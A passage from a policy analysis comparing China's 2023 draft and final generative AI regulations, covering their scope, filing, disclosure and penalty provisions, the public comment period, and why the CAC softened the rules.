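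There is therefore a good argument for exempting the cartoon app, but probably not for exempting a general chatbot. Zhong Lun lists forums, chat rooms, short videos, livestreams and even mini-programs (small apps that run inside larger ones) among the services that already counted.

Neither version called the procedure a licence or gave grounds on which the CAC could refuse one, but in practice it soon looked like a licence. By 4 September 2023, less than a month after the Interim Measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and "received approval" to open their services to the public. Sun and Zeng could not tell whether all eleven had to file or whether some did so as a precaution.

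### Disclosure and penalties

Article 17 of the draft required providers to supply "necessary information" that could affect users' trust or choices, including the source, scale, type and quality of the training data, the rules for human annotation, and the underlying algorithms. The article did not specify who would receive this information. Caroline Meinhardt took it to mean disclosure to users, and the reference to users' trust supports her reading. But providers had to supply the information "in accordance with the requirements" of regulators, so the article could also have meant reports to officials. The difference mattered a great deal to any company that treated its data sources as a trade secret.

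Under the final Article 19, providers must explain their training data, annotation rules and algorithms to regulators during an inspection, and the officials must keep trade secrets confidential. Providers owe users only the general duty in Article 4(5) to make services more transparent. Sun and Zeng consider the new article stricter in one respect, because they read it as requiring companies to hand over the actual data and algorithms. The Chinese wording is less definite, requiring "necessary" technical and data support. An inspector could use this to request the data itself, but the article does not expressly require companies to provide it.

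The draft set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the upper figure is the ordinary legal maximum for departmental rules. Under the Administrative Penalty Law (translated in China Justice Observer's *Administrative Penalty Law of China*, 2021), such rules may create a fine only where no law or administrative regulation covers the violation, and the State Council sets the maximum. A State Council notice of November 2021 set it at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where a violation harms people's life or health or financial security. Anything higher needs the State Council's approval. Because the CAC proposed the ordinary maximum, the small fine does not show that it thought the offences minor.

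Suspension and termination had a weaker legal basis. For violations that no higher law covers, Article 13 of the Penalty Law mentions only warnings, notices of criticism and fines as penalties that departmental rules may create. The law treats orders to suspend or close a business as a separate type of penalty. The CAC might answer that a suspension corrects a violation rather than punishing it, but the State Council's notice also forbids disguising penalties as other measures. However, DigiChina's analysis of the CAC's enforcement powers argues that the CAC answers to the Party and technically falls outside the Penalty Law, though it often follows it.

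Article 21 of the Interim Measures removes the draft's fine and termination of services but keeps suspension. The fine was the penalty that the CAC and its partner agencies most clearly had the power to create. Providers can still be fined under the existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, because Article 21, like the draft, refers violations to those laws first.

### Five cases

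The table applies both versions to five cases, using Sun and Zeng's reading of the draft's Article 2.

| Case | Draft Measures | Interim Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company's in-house tool | Probably outside, if staff are not "the public" | Expressly outside |
| A tutoring app built on another firm's API | Both companies liable as producers; assessment and filing before launch | Tutoring company covered; developer probably covered; assessment and filing only if the app can sway opinion or mobilise people |
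| A downloadable open-weight model | Publisher arguably a provider, but unable to perform many of the duties | Publisher probably outside; anyone who runs the model as a public service is covered |
| A foreign chatbot reachable from China | Covered if aimed at the Chinese public; unclear if merely reachable | Covered if offered to the Chinese public; the CAC can have it blocked |
| A university experiment | Outside unless opened to the public | Expressly outside unless opened to the public |

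The draft's definition of a provider included those who helped others generate content themselves through APIs "and other means". Releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers, could be one of those means. But the publisher cannot filter the output of downloaded copies, check their users' identities or retrain them.

The final text omits the draft's wording on helping others generate content. It also defines the technology (models) separately from the service of generating content for the public. A company that only publishes model weights can therefore argue that it supplies technology rather than a service, although no article expressly exempts it.

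A business that builds a public service on someone else's model is a provider under both the draft and the final rules. Sun and Zeng warned that such a business could find the draft's duties on assessment, disclosure and retraining difficult or impossible to fulfil, because these models often come without full details of their training data. The final text relaxes some of these duties, but regulators can still ask the business to explain the training data, even if it has never seen that data.

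It was unclear whether the draft covered foreign chatbots, because its word 面向 can mean "aimed at" or "towards". Zhong Lun could not tell whether a service had to be designed for people in China or only be available to them, but was sure that it didn't matter where the company and its servers were. Sun and Zeng thought access was enough. On that view, even a company that tried to keep Chinese users out might be covered. ChatGPT, for example, did not accept registrations from China, but sellers were offering logins on the shopping site Taobao soon after its release.

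The final text is clearer about what regulators can do to foreign services than about which ones it covers. A fine of 100,000 yuan would have been hard to collect from a company with no presence in China. Article 20 of the Interim Measures instead has the CAC notify other bodies to take "technical measures", which in practice means blocking the service. A Chinese company that builds a foreign model into its own product is easier to punish. Han Kun's lawyers expected regulators to treat such a company as a provider and penalise it under Article 21.

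Whether the rules apply to a university depends on who can use its experiment. Neither version covers tests by the research team alone, and going by Clifford Chance's advice, the draft probably would not have covered tests with a few pre-selected volunteers either. A web page where anyone in China can try the model is a public service, even if the researchers call it an experiment. Schaefer recalled that after state media had promoted a Fudan University model as China's own ChatGPT, its developers asked everyone to calm down and said they were a tiny team without the resources to run it commercially. If such a team had opened its model to the public under the draft, it would have had to complete the same assessment and filing as Baidu.

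## Who commented, what changed and whether the comments caused it

The CAC softened much of what critics had attacked in the Draft Measures. It is harder to tell whether the criticism caused these changes, because officials make such decisions in meetings that leave no public record.

### The procedure and its dates

Anyone could comment through a Ministry of Justice website, by email or by post, from 11 April to 10 May. The CAC approved a revised text on 23 May, 13 days after the deadline. The CAC signed the Interim Measures with six other agencies on 10 July and published them on 13 July.

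The CAC does not appear to have published the submissions or a count of them. In June 2023, Sun and Zeng inferred their likely content from public statements by companies and lawyers.

Other ministries have a say too. A draft of this kind would normally go round the CAC and the ministries before the public sees it, and round the ministries again after the comment period. Outsiders see only the signatures at the end. The CAC issued all three of its drafts on algorithms and AI in its own name, and other agencies co-signed every final version. Dates from Kawashima and Sheehan show how long each stage took:

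| Rules | CAC publishes draft | CAC approves text | Agencies sign | Signatories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 16 November 2021 (81 days later) | 31 December 2021 (45 days later) | 4 |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 3 November 2022 (279 days later) | 25 November 2022 (22 days later) | 3 |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 23 May 2023 (42 days later) | 10 July 2023 (48 days later) | 7 |

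The CAC finished its own part unusually fast in 2023. The wait for the other signatures was the longest of the three, but by only three days. Kawashima treats the change of course as complete by 23 May. That may be wrong, because the CAC published no version between the April draft and the July rules, and the ministries could have kept changing the text until they signed it.

### What the critics asked for

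The best record of criticism from the comment period comes from a conference at Renmin University of China, about two weeks after the draft appeared. According to Kawashima, Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of Baidu, argued there that requiring accurate output conflicted with the way generative AI works, and that regulators should focus on illegal uses at this early stage. Cheng Ying, a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, objected on similar grounds to a blanket requirement for truthful training data and output. The academy belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which later co-signed the final text, so her expert comments may also have been an early sign of the ministry's views.

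Scholars also proposed specific changes at roundtables and in articles, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), which calls the pushback unprecedented. Sun and Zeng report that seven scholars, whom they do not name, proposed deleting the clause that required a security assessment for every service and assessing only those that could sway or mobilise people, as the final rules do. This is the closest match between a known proposal and the final text, but the CAC's 2018 assessment rules already made the same distinction, so the drafters could have made this change without the scholars' proposal.

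Three days after the draft came out, Irene Zhang reported in the newsletter ChinaTalk that many Chinese lawyers doubted the CAC could enforce it. Some of the legal criticism was published too late to count as input to the consultation, unless the firms had also submitted comments privately. Zhong Lun published its article-by-article commentary on 12 April, well before the 10 May deadline, but the analysis by Duan and colleagues is dated 12 May. *New Draft Regulation Challenges AIGC Industry in China* (Chen and Yan, 2023) is dated 22 May, the day before the CAC approved the draft's replacement.

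Even the state-run China Daily carried some criticism. A commentary on 9 May warned of "heavy transaction and social costs" (China Daily, 2023). The day before, the paper had printed three experts' views, including Liu Feng's "Time to specify AI service management norms". State newspapers seldom criticise settled policy, so the commentary suggests that officials still considered the draft open to debate. This is weak evidence, though, because China Daily is published in English, largely for foreigners.

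Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk among the companies whose feedback appears to have influenced the revision. Singer and Sheehan write that major companies, particularly Baidu, "quietly lobbied" for changes like those the scholars wanted, but they don't say whom Baidu approached or what it argued. The evidence for this private lobbying is Singer and Sheehan's account, whereas Wu's remarks at Renmin University are on record. Their account is plausible because Baidu had a chatbot that only invited users could try and needed workable rules before opening it to everyone.

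### What changed in the regulation as a whole

The Interim Measures have 24 articles, three more than the draft, and much of the new material promotes the industry. Article 3 places "equal emphasis on development and security" and calls for "tolerant and cautious" supervision that varies with the type of service. Article 5 encourages companies to apply generative AI in every industry and supports cooperation between companies, universities and public bodies. Article 6 encourages work on algorithms and chips, the sharing of computing power and the opening of public data for training. The draft's Article 3 covered some of this, but much more briefly. The final text also cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as a legal basis, alongside the three laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

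These articles mostly use the verbs "encourage" and "promote", so they give no company a right to chips or data. Other changes removed or narrowed duties. Sun and Zeng point out that the final rules dropped the draft's ban on profiling users from their prompts. The duty to prevent over-reliance now covers only minors. The final rules also dropped the clause on real names. Jia and Wang (2023) took this to mean, in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, that people could use chatbots anonymously. Kawashima disagrees because the identity checks in the Cybersecurity Law still apply, so that deletion probably changed little.

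The six new signatories were the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency; the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security; and the National Radio and Television Administration. The NDRC was listed directly after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan see this as a challenge to the CAC's dominance, since the order of signatures in China partly reflects bureaucratic influence.

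The order is weaker evidence than they suggest. The six appear in the State Council's usual order for listing its departments, which puts the education ministry ahead of the industry ministry even though it has much less to do with AI. The NDRC's presence is more informative than its place in the list, because it had signed neither of the CAC's earlier rules on algorithms and deep synthesis. Article 16 also gives the NDRC and seven other bodies, including the CAC, a role in supervising generative AI within their own fields.

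### Did the comments cause the changes?

Several observers at the time thought the comments had led to changes. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, an August 2023 commentary from the Berlin research institute MERICS, describes the CAC as receptive to public comments and industry concerns. Han Kun's lawyers wrote that the final text had widely absorbed public feedback. Sun and Zeng write more cautiously that several significant changes "appear attributable" to feedback from industry and legal experts.

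All of these accounts rely on the resemblance between what critics wanted and what the CAC did. This proves little because the main objections were so obvious. Any government engineer could have told the CAC that a language model cannot guarantee the truth. Much better evidence would be an unusual request that appeared in the final text, preferably in the same words, or the submissions themselves together with the 23 May version. The CAC also dropped the profiling ban, although none of the public criticism described above asked it to, which shows how much evidence is missing.

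The CAC approved the rules 13 days after the deadline, which also doesn't settle whether the comments caused the changes. Officials had enough time to read the comments, especially as the main objections were public by the end of April. But they probably didn't have time to rethink the regulation from scratch, so they had most likely started redrafting before the deadline. That would fit equally well with officials listening to early critics or following an order from above to soften the text. If they were following an order, the remaining comments might have made no difference.

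### The economy and the race to catch up

Singer and Sheehan explain the revision mainly by China's weakness at the time. Economic growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022 and the property sector was in crisis. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, and American export controls introduced in October 2022 threatened their supply of advanced chips. MERICS similarly argues that the CAC was regulating a field of intense geopolitical competition, and that its priority on security conflicted with China's wish to innovate.

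Nearly all the conditions this explanation cites already existed on 11 April, when the CAC published the strict version. A weak economy alone therefore can't explain why the retreat came within weeks, though it can explain why the leadership welcomed it.

A statement by the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, is a better candidate for explaining the timing. On 28 April the Politburo called for attention to the development of general AI (通用人工智能), an "ecosystem" for innovation and attention to preventing risks. Kawashima thinks it very likely that the leaders had the draft in mind, and notes that they put development and innovation before risk. The statement does not mention the draft, and its call for attention to risks would have fit the CAC's original version too. But the CAC answers to the Party and could hardly ignore such a statement. It approved the revised text 25 days later.

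If economic policy drove the change, we would expect regulators to have relaxed other technology rules in the same period, including ones that had attracted less criticism. There is some evidence that they did. Kawashima finds that antitrust cases against internet platforms had already declined in 2022. Angela Zhang records in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that China also proposed looser controls on cross-border data transfers in September 2023. This general easing helps explain why regulators loosened the draft, but not why they changed those particular clauses.

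### Bargaining among ministries

Articles 5 and 6 are the best evidence that other ministries rewrote parts of the text. The NDRC and the ministries for science and industry are responsible for promoting AI, not the CAC, so a passage about sharing computing power is unlikely to have started in the CAC's cybersecurity bureau. Kawashima infers that developers and other departments strongly resisted, and adds that Article 16 protects those departments' powers. Angela Zhang says the final text "appears to be" a compromise after intense negotiations.

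Both infer the cause from the outcome. The new signatures do not by themselves prove a dispute, because other agencies had also co-signed the CAC's two earlier rules. Some of the new signatories, such as the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, have no obvious interest in faster growth. The 48 days between approval and signature could reflect hard bargaining, but the agencies took almost as long over the rules on recommendation algorithms. The best evidence would be the unpublished text of 23 May. If it lacked Articles 5 and 6, the ministries almost certainly added them afterwards.

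### Ordinary softening

MERICS ranks the generative AI rules among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. This suggests that the CAC was not just following a habit of asking for a great deal and settling for less, since its earlier drafts would then have shrunk by about as much. The ranking is an expert judgement rather than a count, and a clause-by-clause comparison of all the CAC's drafts with their final versions would be a better test. The CAC kept the ban on prohibited content and the security assessment for influential services, which it presumably cared about most, but it could have done so whether it planned its concessions or was forced into them.

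The CAC could also make the regulation looser if technical standards were going to supply the detail. Between May and July 2023, the national committee for information security standards published two lists of 48 planned standards. According to Sun and Zeng, three of these concerned generative AI and would shape how regulators enforced the final rules.

The comments probably influenced individual clauses, but the leadership's priorities and other ministries probably had more influence on the decision to soften the text. This would fit Sheehan's account of the CAC's two earlier rules, in which top leaders set a general direction and the bureaucracy turns proposals from scholars and companies into text. The evidence supports moderate confidence at most, and it doesn't show which of the ministries' views were their own and which came from companies.

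### A signal to investors and officials

Angela Zhang argues that the Interim Measures mostly restate existing law and give the public little protection, and that their main effect was to signal support for the industry. Investors needed reassurance because the government's 2020–2022 campaign against technology companies had wiped more than US$1 trillion off the companies' market value. Zhang also expected the signal to discourage officials and judges from enforcing the rules harshly. She considered the signal credible because several agencies had agreed on it.

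The timing supports Zhang's argument. Jia and Wang report that on 12 July, the day before publication, Premier Li Qiang met the leading internet companies and the NDRC endorsed some of their technology projects. But Zhang concedes that "interim" rules make a weak commitment, since the government can replace them. The signal also did not extend to everyone. Around the beginning of August, Apple removed more than a hundred ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store, on what Zhang describes as official orders. Kawashima also stresses how much room the final text leaves for political control of output and training data.

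### Did the rules hold Chinese AI back?

In April 2023 Irene Zhang warned that China's preference for controlling information "may dramatically hinder" its language models and leave the country a step behind the West. Other specialists gave similar warnings that summer. Angela Zhang argued the opposite in Nikkei Asia on 18 May, five days before the CAC approved the softer text, under the headline "China Has Too Much Invested in AI to Smother Its Development".

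Her forecast has held up better. Singer and Sheehan place DeepSeek-R1, which a little-known Chinese company released in early 2025, at the global frontier. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models are American, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. "A pace behind" describes that gap fairly well, but "dramatically" does not.

However, the pessimists' forecast was about the rules as drafted, and the guarantees of accurate output and clean data and the three-month deadline never took effect. DeepSeek's success therefore can't show that those clauses would have been harmless. But it is evidence against the broader claim that censorship alone would cripple Chinese models, because the ban on prohibited content survived and developers caught up anyway. Export controls are another plausible cause of the remaining gap. Singer and Sheehan mention that a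 shortage of advanced chips may have delayed DeepSeek's next model.

The approval requirement did not stop new services either. Companies registered 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024, which matches Kawashima's total of 302 by 31 December 2024. These figures exclude companies that gave up or never applied, and they do not measure how much the approved chatbots refuse to discuss. Singer and Sheehan read the faster pace as a sign that the CAC had become confident it could control what models write. They also suggest that officials may have come to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media, because a forbidden post can reach millions of people and a chatbot's answer reaches only one user.
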